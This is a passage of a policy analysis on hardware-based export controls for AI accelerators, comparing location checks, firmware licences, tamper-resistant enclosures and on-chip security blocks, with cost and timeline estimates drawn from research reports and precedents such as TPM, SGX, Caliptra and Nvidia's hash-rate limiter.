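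This account fits what Nvidia has said and done in public, though it would be weak evidence on its own, since it is one politician's memory of a private conversation and he is promoting the bill. Mulligan reports that Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that a system to transmit "limited telemetry", including location, would be technically feasible. Nvidia then built one. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* also cites independent experts who agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

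Location verification is hard to describe as new, since companies already use pings to check that data stays in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. It is difficult to know whether a ping is genuine, but Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus thinks authenticated connections can solve this.

The industry has a better case when it calls the checks "untested". A prototype on an H100 doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms across thousands of data centres, or how many customers would refuse to open their firewalls. In July 2025, trade groups asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before it legislated. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, objects to their demand for validation at "a global deployment scale" first, because nobody can test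 at that scale without deploying. The objection is fair, but Nvidia could still run a smaller trial on a few thousand chips in several countries and publish the error rates before anyone relied on the checks.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that owners could route pings through proxy networks or disable them, and that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

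The proxy argument is weak against signed replies because a proxy without the chip's key has to fetch the answer from the real chip, which adds delay. Hoefer is right that a location check can't show who is using a chip, but it can still detect chips smuggled to the wrong country, which is the problem the bill addresses. He is also right that owners can switch the checks off.

### Silent chips and owners with tools

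A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be in a repair shop, behind a broken network connection or in a data centre that its owner has deliberately cut off from the internet. Suppose a regulator expects daily replies from a million chips, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are silent for ordinary reasons. If smugglers hold another 5,000 silent chips, four out of every five silent chips have not been smuggled.

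It helps to wait before acting on a fault, because most ordinary ones end within days. Under the unsigned outline, owners would also report when they resell or retire a chip, and a suspicious location would be flagged only if the pattern was consistent over hours or days. For data centres with no internet connection, the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* suggests periodic on-site audits.

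Operating licences would give owners a reason to keep their chips in contact, because a chip that stopped receiving licences would soon stop working. With location checks alone, a chip that doesn't respond keeps working. This may be one reason Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

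Neither control offers strong protection against an owner who has plenty of time to work on the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that such an owner might extract the secret key, and a signed reply would then no longer prove where the chip is. They propose identifying each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Those results are weak evidence of how well the method would work across millions of GPUs, many of which may look alike.

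Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat firmware licences too, but he expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips needed to train a large AI model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a similarly modest goal for firmware controls: to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That goal seems realistic for now, but a determined government could probably get around the controls better than the average smuggler.

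The law may also have to specify what happens when location verification fails. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that a draft of the bill did not explain how to verify a chip's location once attackers had compromised its secure environment, and that it set no enforcement measures for users who fake their signals.

### What it would cost

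IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure appears to cover the servers as well as the code, although Transformer applies it to the firmware update alone. IAPS expected several dozen landmark servers to be enough. It very tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years.

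Transformer attributes a much larger estimate to IAPS: 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The estimates probably differ partly because a few dozen landmarks may be enough to show that most chips are outside restricted countries, while locating them to within 100 kilometres takes far more. Renting space on existing cloud servers, as the H100 team did, could cost less.

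Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor in either case. Nvidia's revenue in its most recent quarter averaged $12.5 million about every 14 minutes.

### How long each part takes

Transformer also reports IAPS's best-known estimate, that systematic use of the location features could take as little as six months. Petrie thinks a company could write a proof of concept for operating licences in three months and a more robust version in six, and in the best case deploy it on both new and existing chips within 12 months. He calls the development times rough because the chips' details are not public.

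These estimates are compatible once the tasks are separate. In the table below, the writing times follow Petrie and the others are planning assumptions.

| Task | Fast case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Write the firmware | 3 months | 6 months |
| Test it and fix the flaws | 1 month | 4 months |
| Roll it out to cooperative customers | 2 months | 8 months |
| **Total** | **6 months** | **18 months** |
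| Set up and calibrate landmarks (in parallel) | 2 months | 6 months |

The fast case is plausible only for location checks. They are simpler than licences because the firmware doesn't have to count cycles or halt the chip, and the H100 team has already built a prototype. Even so, one month of testing is very little for code that attackers will study closely. Petrie recommends that outside auditors and researchers try to break the licensing design, since chip companies have an incentive to keep the work cheap and avoid disrupting customers. A mistake in licensing firmware could also shut down thousands of chips in legal use.

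Setting up the landmark servers need not add any delay, because a company can rent them and calibrate them against each other while its engineers write the code. Someone still has to decide whether the chip companies or a government agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security should run them, a question IAPS leaves open.

Customers are harder to hurry because they have to change their firewall rules and schedule downtime, and a cloud company would normally test new firmware on a few machines before updating the rest. New chips avoid most of these delays because Nvidia could install the firmware and block older versions at the factory. On the assumptions above, the first such chips could ship after four to ten months, well before most existing customers had finished updating.

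For chips already in use, Petrie suggests that governments compel the update if they can. Otherwise, governments could make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Those incentives should work on a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation, but they have little effect on someone who bought smuggled chips and has no warranty to lose.

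The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that a firmware update would reveal where previously exported GPUs have gone. The update could directly locate only the chips whose owners install it. But if a registry recorded every exported chip and its buyer, as IAPS suggests, investigators could set aside the chips that had checked in from the right place and ask the buyers of the others where theirs were.

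## How long would controls built into the silicon take?

A simple control that needs new circuits would probably take a company like Nvidia two to four years from the decision to build it to the first shipment. A control that could withstand attacks by a government with the chip in its own laboratory might take twice as long, and there is little evidence that anyone can yet build one for an accelerator.

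Researchers have proposed three main ways to give AI chips stronger hardware controls than they have now: a security module inside the chip, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, and thousands of tiny off-switches spread through the chip's circuits.

### A hardened security module

In January 2024, CNAS outlined a security module that would sit on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a current operating licence. If a check failed, the module would stop the chip from running. Owners would therefore have to install updates that fix newly found flaws.

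Current accelerators already have some of these parts, and CNAS thinks companies could probably close the gaps with moderate effort. Physical protection is the hard part, and CNAS estimates that leading firms could solve it with 18 months to 4 years of technical effort.

It isn't clear whether "effort" includes manufacturing. If it doesn't, adding the 18 to 24 months that probably pass between a design freeze and the first shipment makes the range three to six years.

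### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) design puts a guarantee processor beside the accelerator. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which this processor can check, encrypt or block data. An interlock stops the accelerator from executing any instruction the processor has not approved.

FlexHEG is designed mainly to let countries verify agreements about AI development, so it can do far more than an export control needs to. For instance, it could add up all the computation used to train a model. A version that only checked locations and licences would need much less software but the same enclosure.

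Sensors measure the electrical resistance or capacitance of the enclosure's mesh to detect cuts, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged. If they detected a cut, the system would wipe the secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

Companies have protected small cryptographic processors this way for more than 20 years. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues work through the case of a thick copper wall that carries the heat straight out of the chip:

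```
temperature difference = power x wall thickness / (chip area x conductivity)
                       = 700 W x 0.02 m / (0.00082 m² x 401 W/m°C)
                       = about 42°C
```

If cooling kept the outside of the enclosure at 20°C, the chip would run at about 62°C, which is acceptable. A chip of the same size that used 1,400 watts would run at about 105°C, so the enclosure would need a thinner wall or internal liquid cooling. An enclosure that works for one generation of chips may therefore not work for the next.

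Engineers also have to let signals between chips pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that high-bandwidth links have to cross the wall because accelerators exchange so much data.

An enclosure around several accelerators would be quicker to design, because it wouldn't have to fit closely around one chip. But accelerators often fail, and technicians would have trouble replacing one without weakening the protection. An attacker who got through a shared enclosure would also gain access to several chips at once.

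A company can build FlexHEG into the chip or its board, or retrofit it. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card in existing servers with one that contains the guarantee processor. Another company might be able to do this without the accelerator designer's help, but smugglers could divert some chips before anyone installs the new card. If the guarantee processor is on the same die as the accelerator, every chip leaves the factory with it.

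### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's embedded security blocks have no central module for an attacker to defeat. The logic that each block guards could be a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it guards doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
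3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits, then adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the logic stops working again.

The circuit that checks the signature takes up most of the block, and so accounts for most of the 0.5% that the blocks would add to an H100:

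```
9,000 gates x 4 transistors          = 36,000 transistors
with the rest of the block           = under 40,000 transistors
10,000 blocks x 40,000 transistors   = 400 million transistors
400 million / 80 billion             = 0.5% of the chip
```

This counts transistors, not area, and the wiring between blocks could take up more space. Petrie puts the total below 1%, so area is unlikely to be an obstacle, but he expects that placing thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout. Someone would also have to check that every path through the chip passes several blocks, since an attacker could otherwise rewrite a program to use only unguarded paths.

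The number of blocks is the main defence. Suppose an attacker can disable one block with an ion beam 99.9% of the time, and each failure ruins the chip. The chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

That calculation assumes the attacks succeed or fail independently. A logical flaw shared by all the blocks would let an attacker defeat them all at once, and a company could not correct the circuits with a firmware update. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. This makes sense for security but would lengthen the schedule, because engineers would have to verify every kind, and a fault in any of them could shut down chips in legal use.

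Ansari objects that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie answers that the features on advanced chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely. He would accept an enclosure as an additional layer, although that would bring back the heat problem.

Petrie says only that such hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. Based on the normal schedule for a new accelerator, a rough estimate is two to three years, assuming a company needs 6 to 12 months to design and verify the blocks and ships the chip 18 to 24 months after the design freeze. If the company launches chips annually, just missing a freeze could add another year.

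### A cheaper option: existing counters

The H100 already has counters that record how many calculations it performs and how much data it moves. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, to adapt these counters and add logic that enforces a limit set by a licence. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure and limit use, because most of the hardware already exists.

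It would also be the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari recommends them for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, but an exporter worried about smuggling would need something stronger.

### Where the longer estimates come from

Two later accounts take longer figures from the full CNAS report but differ on what the extra years are for. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years for sufficiently widespread deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

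*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article, estimates that it would take 6 to 12 years from early 2026 to develop full tamper-proofing and replace the chips in major data centres. It starts with a figure of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing, from a CNAS table that gives times for different types of attacker, and treats this as development time alone. It then subtracts a year for progress since 2024 and adds three to five years for replacing the chips.

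Both accounts reach eight years before the forecaster makes adjustments, so one of them may be wrong about what the number covers. If CNAS's eight years already include deployment, the forecaster has counted deployment twice. If they cover development alone, CNAS's estimate for the hardest case is twice the four-year upper limit in its summary. The summary contains neither the four-to-eight-year range nor the extra four years for deployment, so only the range of 18 months to 4 years can be attributed to CNAS with confidence.

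The forecaster's one-year discount is also hard to justify. The same article reports that FlexHEG work has stalled, and the forecaster admits being quite uncertain about the discount.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne separately estimated that it might take one to four years to add FlexHEG to all leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier AI development, based on data about Nvidia chips from the research institute Epoch AI. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work.

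One year is too short for new silicon at Nvidia if at least 18 months pass between freezing a design and shipping the chip. A year is more plausible for a change to the circuit board, which Petrie and Aarne include in the same category. They also wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. It now looks too late for new silicon to meet that date, since even a design frozen in December 2026 would not ship before mid-2028.

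Retrofits should be faster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The forecasting article cites a FlexHEG report for the claim that deploying retrofitted parts could take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. The 2024 interim report uses the same range as a design constraint, saying that companies should be able to manufacture the system at scale within two to four years, or ideally sooner. Because that range is a target, it does not support the forecast.

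| Mechanism | Attacker assumed | Development | Deployment | Who estimated it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence in firmware | Smugglers without expensive equipment | 3–6 months | Within 12 months of the start, at best | Petrie | Rough judgement, without access to the chips' private details |
| Existing counters with a licence limit | Cooperative cloud companies | "Near-term", no figure | No figure | Ansari, on RAND's proposal | Review of published work |
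| Hardened security module | Varies, up to openly hostile | 18 months–4 years | 4 more years, according to Ansari | CNAS | Judgement, assuming leading firms do the work |
| Retrofitted FlexHEG | States, within an inspection regime | Under 2 years for one version | No figure | Scher and Thiergart | Literature and discussions with experts |
| Retrofitted tamper-evident control | Owners who allow inspections | 1–4 years | 2–4 years | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | CNAS's table and a FlexHEG report |
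| FlexHEG built into the chip or board | States | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | Petrie and Aarne | Rough judgement, then data on Nvidia chips |
| Embedded security blocks | A secret $1 billion project; ideally a state | "Years" | Longer still | Petrie | General experience with hardware |
| Fully tamper-proof control | A state | 4–8 years, or 3–7 after the discount | 3–5 years | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | CNAS's table and the forecaster's own adjustments |

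The deployment figures have different end points. Petrie and Aarne count the time until older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI work, though many of those chips could still be running. The forecaster counts the time until major data centres have replaced most of their hardware. The calculation behind that forecast gives about 1.4 years, and the forecaster more than doubles it to allow for slower production, delivery and installation.

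### What the estimates rest on

The estimates in the table are less independent than they seem. Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG reports, and James Petrie worked on the FlexHEG reports, the firmware design and the security blocks. Ansari and the forecaster borrow from CNAS. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The estimates for new silicon also depend on chip companies' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne start counting when a manufacturer begins active work, and CNAS counts effort by leading firms. Neither includes any time spent persuading or compelling a company to start. The forecaster notes that chip companies have not led the work on tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing so far.

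People who build secure hardware have been more cautious about dates. Several hardware-security researchers attended the workshop that O'Gara and colleagues reported on in 2025. They identified lead time as an important consideration and resistance to state-level attackers as an unsolved problem. Nvidia's engineers could give a better estimate than any of these researchers.

### What exists so far

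Petrie and colleagues set out in 2024 to build a FlexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders that month.

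No FlexHEG projects were active by early 2026. The forecaster blames high costs and the lack of an obvious market. The $4 million in funding was also small for the chip industry. It could pay for research and prototypes, but not for one set of masks for a leading accelerator.

Two start-ups were still working on parts of the problem. Tamper Sec was developing physical defences that customers could retrofit to existing high-performance servers. Earendil was working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Neither had published enough for outsiders to compare its products with the protection that CNAS described.

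Petrie's paper on security blocks presents a design, not a test chip. The main circuits, including compact signature checkers and random-number generators, exist separately, but he does not report a trial of thousands of them working together in an accelerator. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering, a category that includes Petrie's blocks and FlexHEG, among the mechanisms that need research and lack working prototypes. The FlexHEG demonstration used a set of separate components on a bench, which is much less than a secure accelerator.

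A company could shorten the schedule by testing the security block on a small, cheap chip before committing to a full accelerator. The test could reveal logical flaws while they were still inexpensive to fix, but it would not show whether the block interferes with an accelerator's layout.

### Why a state with the chip takes longest to stop

Tamper-evident hardware works best against an owner who wants to avoid getting caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that such an owner won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

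Inspectors can have a high chance of detecting tampering without opening every server. Suppose a government secretly alters 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, and inspectors examine 300 at random. They would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if tampering always leaves visible traces.

A state that has smuggled its chips, or has decided to break an agreement openly, doesn't care about leaving those traces. It can refuse inspections, attack the chips as often as it likes and ruin hundreds of them while it learns. The hardware has to disable itself before the attacker can disable the sensors, the battery or the fuses. It also can't be too sensitive, because a false alarm would permanently destroy an expensive accelerator.

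Existing security features offer little help. Accelerators and server processors have trusted execution environments, protected areas that keep code and data private from the rest of the machine. Today's environments do not withstand physical attacks and require users to trust the manufacturer, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024).

A state might also interfere before the chip is finished, by altering the design or the manufacturing process. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to compare their circuits with that design. Both checks take time, and the second can't start until the factory has made some chips.

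Testing these controls is also harder to finish than testing a chip's speed, because a foreign intelligence service may have an attack that the engineers have never seen. Petrie and colleagues concluded from public research that the best enclosures are very difficult to get around, but they did not know whether a state could do it or how much doing so would cost per chip.

If testers find a weakness in the circuits, the company has to correct the silicon. If the first protected chip ships after two to four years and each correction takes about two more years to reach customers, one correction brings the total to four to six years, and two bring it to six to eight. Four to eight years is a plausible range for developing controls meant to resist attacks by a state, even if CNAS meant something else in its table.

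A regulator might not need to wait for a chip that no state can break. Petrie's main test case is a secret project that spends $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That allows at most $100,000 per chip, so the project would fail if each chip cost more than that to unlock, even if every chip could be broken. Independent laboratories could test a design against a cost target like this, although a government with a larger budget might still be willing to pay.

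## How long did earlier security features take to reach chips in use?

Earlier computer security features usually reached their first product two to four years after someone publicly proposed them. Wide use took much longer, about five and a half years for one feature and 14 for another. The forecasts for governed chips are therefore about right for the first product, but the most optimistic ones look too short for wide use.

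Six cases have enough public dates to compare:

- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores a PC's keys and records which code the PC ran as it started.
- Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep code and data in protected memory that even the operating system can't read.
- Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 extends the same kind of protection to a GPU.
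- Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that any company can build into its own chips.
- Nvidia's hash-rate limiter slowed down gaming cards when their owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.
- The US emergency-call rule made phone companies able to locate a mobile phone that dials 911.

In the table, "general availability" means the maker supports the feature for production use by customers. "Wide use" has no standard definition, so each row lists the milestone used for it.

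| Case | First public proposal | Finished specification | First product | General availability | Wide use | Proposal to product | Product to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | October 1999 | Early 2001 | 2002 | 2002 | July 2016 (required in new Windows 10 PCs) | 2–3 years | About 14 years |
| Intel SGX | June 2013 | September 2013 | Autumn 2015 | Autumn 2015 | April 2021 (in Intel's main server processors) | About 2.3 years | About 5.5 years |
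| H100 confidential computing | March 2022 | No shared standard | Autumn 2022 (chip), July 2023 (early access) | April 2024 | No public figure | 6 months to the chip, 16 to early access | Unknown |
| Caliptra | October 2022 | February–April 2024 | 2025–2026, as planned | Not confirmed | Not reached | 2–4 years, as planned | Unknown |
| Hash-rate limiter | February 2021 | None published | February 2021 | February 2021 | Mid-2021 (on most new cards in the series) | 1 week | About 3 months |
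| Emergency-call location | October 1994 | June 1996, revised in 1999 and 2000 | October 2001 | October 2001 | After the deadline of December 2005 for several carriers | 7 years | More than 4 years |

### Announcements come late in the work

The shortest intervals in the table understate development time. Nvidia announced the hash-rate limiter a week before the first card went on sale, so nearly all the engineering must have come before the announcement.

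The H100's confidential computing also took longer to develop than the chip's dates suggest, because Nvidia began experimenting with it on the previous generation, Ampere. Ampere already had circuits to stop people from copying protected video. New firmware could use those circuits to create a protected area of GPU memory, and Microsoft tried the result with selected cloud customers. The retrofit kept data secret, but Nvidia needed new hardware to keep code secret and to stop attackers from altering data or code.

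Nvidia's engineers asked for that hardware late in the H100's development, and the other teams found a way to include it. This suggests that a late request from a regulator might also be met, but the engineers' request may still have come before the design freeze, and Nvidia had its own commercial reasons for wanting the feature.

Nvidia had also been adding the underlying security features for years. It lists firmware authentication in Volta, its 2017 architecture, then encrypted firmware and protection against induced faults in the next two architectures. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust and attestation of its boot code. A company that started without these features would probably need longer.

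### Caliptra: eighteen months to agree, then two years to build

Caliptra is a better test because its designers published an early draft. They announced it on 18 October 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware*, 2022), when the specification was at version 0.5 (Security Boulevard, *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust*, 2022). Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after (SemiAnalysis, *Caliptra*).

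Version 1.0 took most of that time. The CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation project that manages the code, dates it to February 2024 in a roadmap in *Caliptra* (2025). Shah (2024), in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, reported the final version in April and wrote that the first chips would reach the market in 2026.

The target therefore seems to have slipped by about two years, although some of the gap may be due to wording. A company can have Caliptra "in silicon" when the factory returns its first test chips, well before customers can buy the finished chips.

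The time from the finished Caliptra specification to the expected chips is a more useful measure. It is at least 20 months, from late April 2024 to January 2026, which fits the estimate that a large chip's design freezes 18 to 24 months before shipment. The companies that wrote the specification could follow every draft, but they still didn't expect to sell chips much sooner.

Caliptra may have reached smaller devices first. In October 2024, the storage company ScaleFlux announced a solid-state drive controller that includes Caliptra (StorageNewsletter, *ScaleFlux Unveils 3 New SoC Controllers, FX5016 PCIe 5.0 SSD Controller*, 2024). According to TechPowerUp, ScaleFlux planned to send samples soon and expected its partners to start production in 2025. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a chip that manages servers. These chips are much simpler than an accelerator, and ScaleFlux's plan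 doesn't prove that any products shipped on time.

There is less evidence for accelerators. AMD said in October 2025 that its MI400 accelerator would support the Open Compute Project's form of attestation in 2026, according to Converge Digest, but a chip could do that without containing Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance reports a stronger promise, a commitment to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips and AMD's server chips, but gives no shipping date.

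The delay had little to do with Caliptra's size. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, gives the gate count and memory for version 2.0. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, the total is small:

```
1.64 million gates x 4 transistors   = about 6.6 million transistors
585 KB of memory x 6 per bit         = about 29 million transistors
total / 80 billion (an H100)         = about 0.04%
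```

Agreeing on a design probably took longer than designing the circuits. SemiAnalysis understood that Google and Microsoft had each wanted a different root of trust from their suppliers, and that AMD pushed them towards a common design. The CHIPS Alliance writes that it was hard to get the partners to agree and to settle on a core set of functions. Microsoft also hired a security firm to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), so the developers had outside findings to address before they finished version 1.0.

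The specification has kept changing. Version 2.0, dated April 2025 in the roadmap, added cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The hardware code for version 2.1 followed on 15 October 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). Speakers at an October 2026 conference were due to present work on version 2.2, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). A designer ready to finalize a chip in mid-2024 could use version 1.0 or wait about a year for the new cryptography. Companies that build export controls into their chips will face the same choice if the government keeps improving the standard.

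### The H100 shipped well before its security feature was ready

Customers began receiving H100s in autumn 2022, but they couldn't try confidential computing until July 2023. Nvidia at first advised them to test it only with synthetic data and non-proprietary AI models. The feature became generally available on 25 April 2024, according to Nvidia's *Confidential Compute*, about 18 months after the first shipments.

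Nvidia had to write new firmware, change its driver and set up a service to check attestations. It also depended on other companies' processors, because an H100 in confidential mode exchanges data with a protected program on the server's CPU, and the CPU needs a matching feature to run that program. AMD's recent server processors had one, but Intel had enabled its version only for selected customers during early access. A location check wouldn't need a matching CPU feature.

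The first general release was also limited to one GPU in each virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server), although companies use many GPUs together to train and run large models. Nvidia added support for eight H100s or H200s in version 12.8 of its CUDA software in early 2025, more than two years after the first H100s shipped. To keep the GPUs fast, Nvidia removed encryption from the links between them.

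Blackwell started with the same restriction. By August 2025, confidential computing was generally available on the B200, but still for only one GPU per virtual machine, according to Nvidia (2025). StorageReview reported from Vera Rubin's launch that it is the first generation to protect a whole rack, with encryption on every link. Nvidia took about four and a half years from announcing the H100 to shipping production systems that protect a whole rack.

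Real use also exposed a fault in attestation. Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements the GPU reports. Nvidia warned customers that, with some driver versions, a genuine, healthy GPU could fail attestation after this repair. Those versions came from the same series as the driver for the first general release. If a regulator had been relying on these reports, some lawful owners would have come under suspicion because their GPUs had been repaired.

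The H100's record makes the longer firmware estimates more believable. Confidential computing is much more work than a location check, so the 18 months it took don't rule out developing a location check in six months. Operating licences are more comparable to confidential computing because they also affect how the chip starts and can stop a customer's work, so developing them from scratch in twelve months would be fast.

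General availability is also weak evidence of use. Microsoft's cloud was offering confidential H100 machines by 2025, according to Kelly, but customers have to choose them, and there is no public figure for the share of H100s that run in this mode.

### Why the TPM and SGX took so long to spread

Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the alliance behind the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in October 1999. The alliance published its first specification in early 2001, and IBM was selling laptops with a compliant chip by 2002. The TPM was quick to add because it was a small chip on the circuit board, so nobody had to redesign the processor.

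For years, the TPM had few uses that mattered to ordinary buyers. Many PCs shipped with it switched off, and manufacturers often left it out of cheaper models. Critics also worried that software companies would use it to control what people did with their own computers.

Two changes made the TPM standard. Processor makers began to offer a TPM that ran in the processor's own firmware, which removed most of the cost. Microsoft then required the newer TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 PCs from July 2016, about two years after that specification was released. Windows 11 extended the requirement to upgrades of existing PCs when it came out in October 2021, 19 years after the first TPM products. Shah says all machines that run Windows 11 must have a TPM.

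Microsoft, a dominant software company, thus achieved in about two years what 12 years of voluntary adoption had not. However, it could act quickly because the parts already existed. The same demand in 2002 would have required PC makers to buy a separate chip for every machine.

Intel described SGX in research papers in June 2013 and sold the first processors with it in autumn 2015. The first versions protected at most 128 megabytes of memory, too little for many server programs, and developers had to rewrite their software to use it. Researchers also found a series of attacks, and Intel had to release updates to counter them. Intel's main line of server processors didn't get SGX until April 2021, in a version that could protect far more memory.

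By then, Intel had started to remove SGX from its new consumer processors. It kept the feature in server processors, and Kelly lists SGX machines as generally available in Microsoft's cloud. The number of PCs with SGX began to fall as people replaced older machines. A chip maker could similarly drop an export control that isn't mandatory, so even if one generation of chips had the control, the next might not.

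### The emergency-call rule

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the only regulator in these cases that ordered a feature into devices and set targets for how many people had to have it. It proposed the rule in October 1994, after a rise in 911 calls from mobile phones that dispatchers couldn't locate. The final rule of June 1996 gave carriers until October 2001 to locate callers to within about 125 metres in two-thirds of calls.

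The FCC had expected carriers to do this with equipment in their networks. Satellite positioning in the phone itself soon looked practical too, so in 1999 the FCC allowed it and set a separate timetable, which it revised in September 2000. A carrier that chose this route had to meet these targets:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2001 | Start selling phones that can be located |
| 31 December 2001 | 25% of newly activated phones |
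| 30 June 2002 | 50% of newly activated phones |
| 31 December 2002 | All newly activated digital phones |
| 31 December 2005 | 95% of all subscribers' phones |

Sprint began selling a phone with satellite positioning in October 2001. The large carriers still weren't ready to meet the full schedule, and that month the FCC gave them later interim targets but kept the final deadline.

Several carriers, including Sprint Nextel, Alltel and U.S. Cellular, then missed the deadline, partly because some customers were happy with their old phones and wouldn't replace them. A software fault in 2004 had also set Nextel back by disabling the location feature in many of its phones. Sprint Nextel asked for two more years.

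The FCC refused these three carriers' requests in January 2007 and proposed fines that August, 20 months after the deadline. Sprint Nextel's was about $1.3 million and Alltel's about $1 million. Sprint Nextel had revenue of roughly $40 billion a year, so its fine was much too small to justify a costly campaign to replace customers' phones.

Even with a legal deadline, reaching 95% coverage took more than four years from the first product, although most people replaced their phones every two or three years. The FCC's best decision was to set separate targets for new phones and for all phones in use. If it had counted only new phones, it could have declared success at the end of 2002 while millions of callers still could not be located.

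### A limit that owners wanted to remove

Nvidia's hash-rate limiter is the closest precedent for an operating licence, since both restrict what people can do with a chip they own. In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find them. Nvidia designed the RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and sold miners a separate line of products.

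The first version worked for less than three weeks. Nvidia put a stronger version on most of its new cards from late May. That version worked as intended for about three months, then lost part of its effect, and was completely ineffective within a year.

This is a poor record, but an operating licence would work differently. The limiter had to detect one kind of calculation without affecting games, whereas a licence check only has to verify a signature. Nvidia also had less at stake than a government trying to stop smuggling. The limiter still shows how quickly a control can fail when thousands of owners would earn money by removing it.

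Nvidia didn't slow down the cards it had already sold. That avoided a dispute with existing customers, but miners could keep using their older cards at full speed. Similarly, if a government required operating licences only for new accelerators, older ones could keep running without them.

### Which cases resemble governed chips?

None of the six features matches a governed chip in every way that affects the schedule. The most important differences are whether the feature is compulsory, whether the chip's owner wants it, and how many companies have to act.

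SGX, the H100's confidential mode and the limiter each came from a single company. Nvidia could likewise start on an export control without waiting for its rivals, which would save most of the 16 to 18 months that Caliptra's backers spent on a specification. If the government instead wanted one standard for Nvidia, AMD and Google, the companies would probably need much of that time.

Caliptra is formally voluntary, but SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require it from every company that supplied chips to their data centres. A few large cloud companies could require built-in export controls in the same way, but they would have less reason to, because Caliptra protects their own servers and an export control mainly serves the government.

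Most owners in these cases gained something from the feature or lost nothing. An emergency caller wants to be found, and a bank that rents a confidential GPU wants its data kept secret. Lawful buyers of accelerators would probably cooperate with location checks if the checks were cheap and reliable. Smugglers are much more like the miners, and they have more money at stake.

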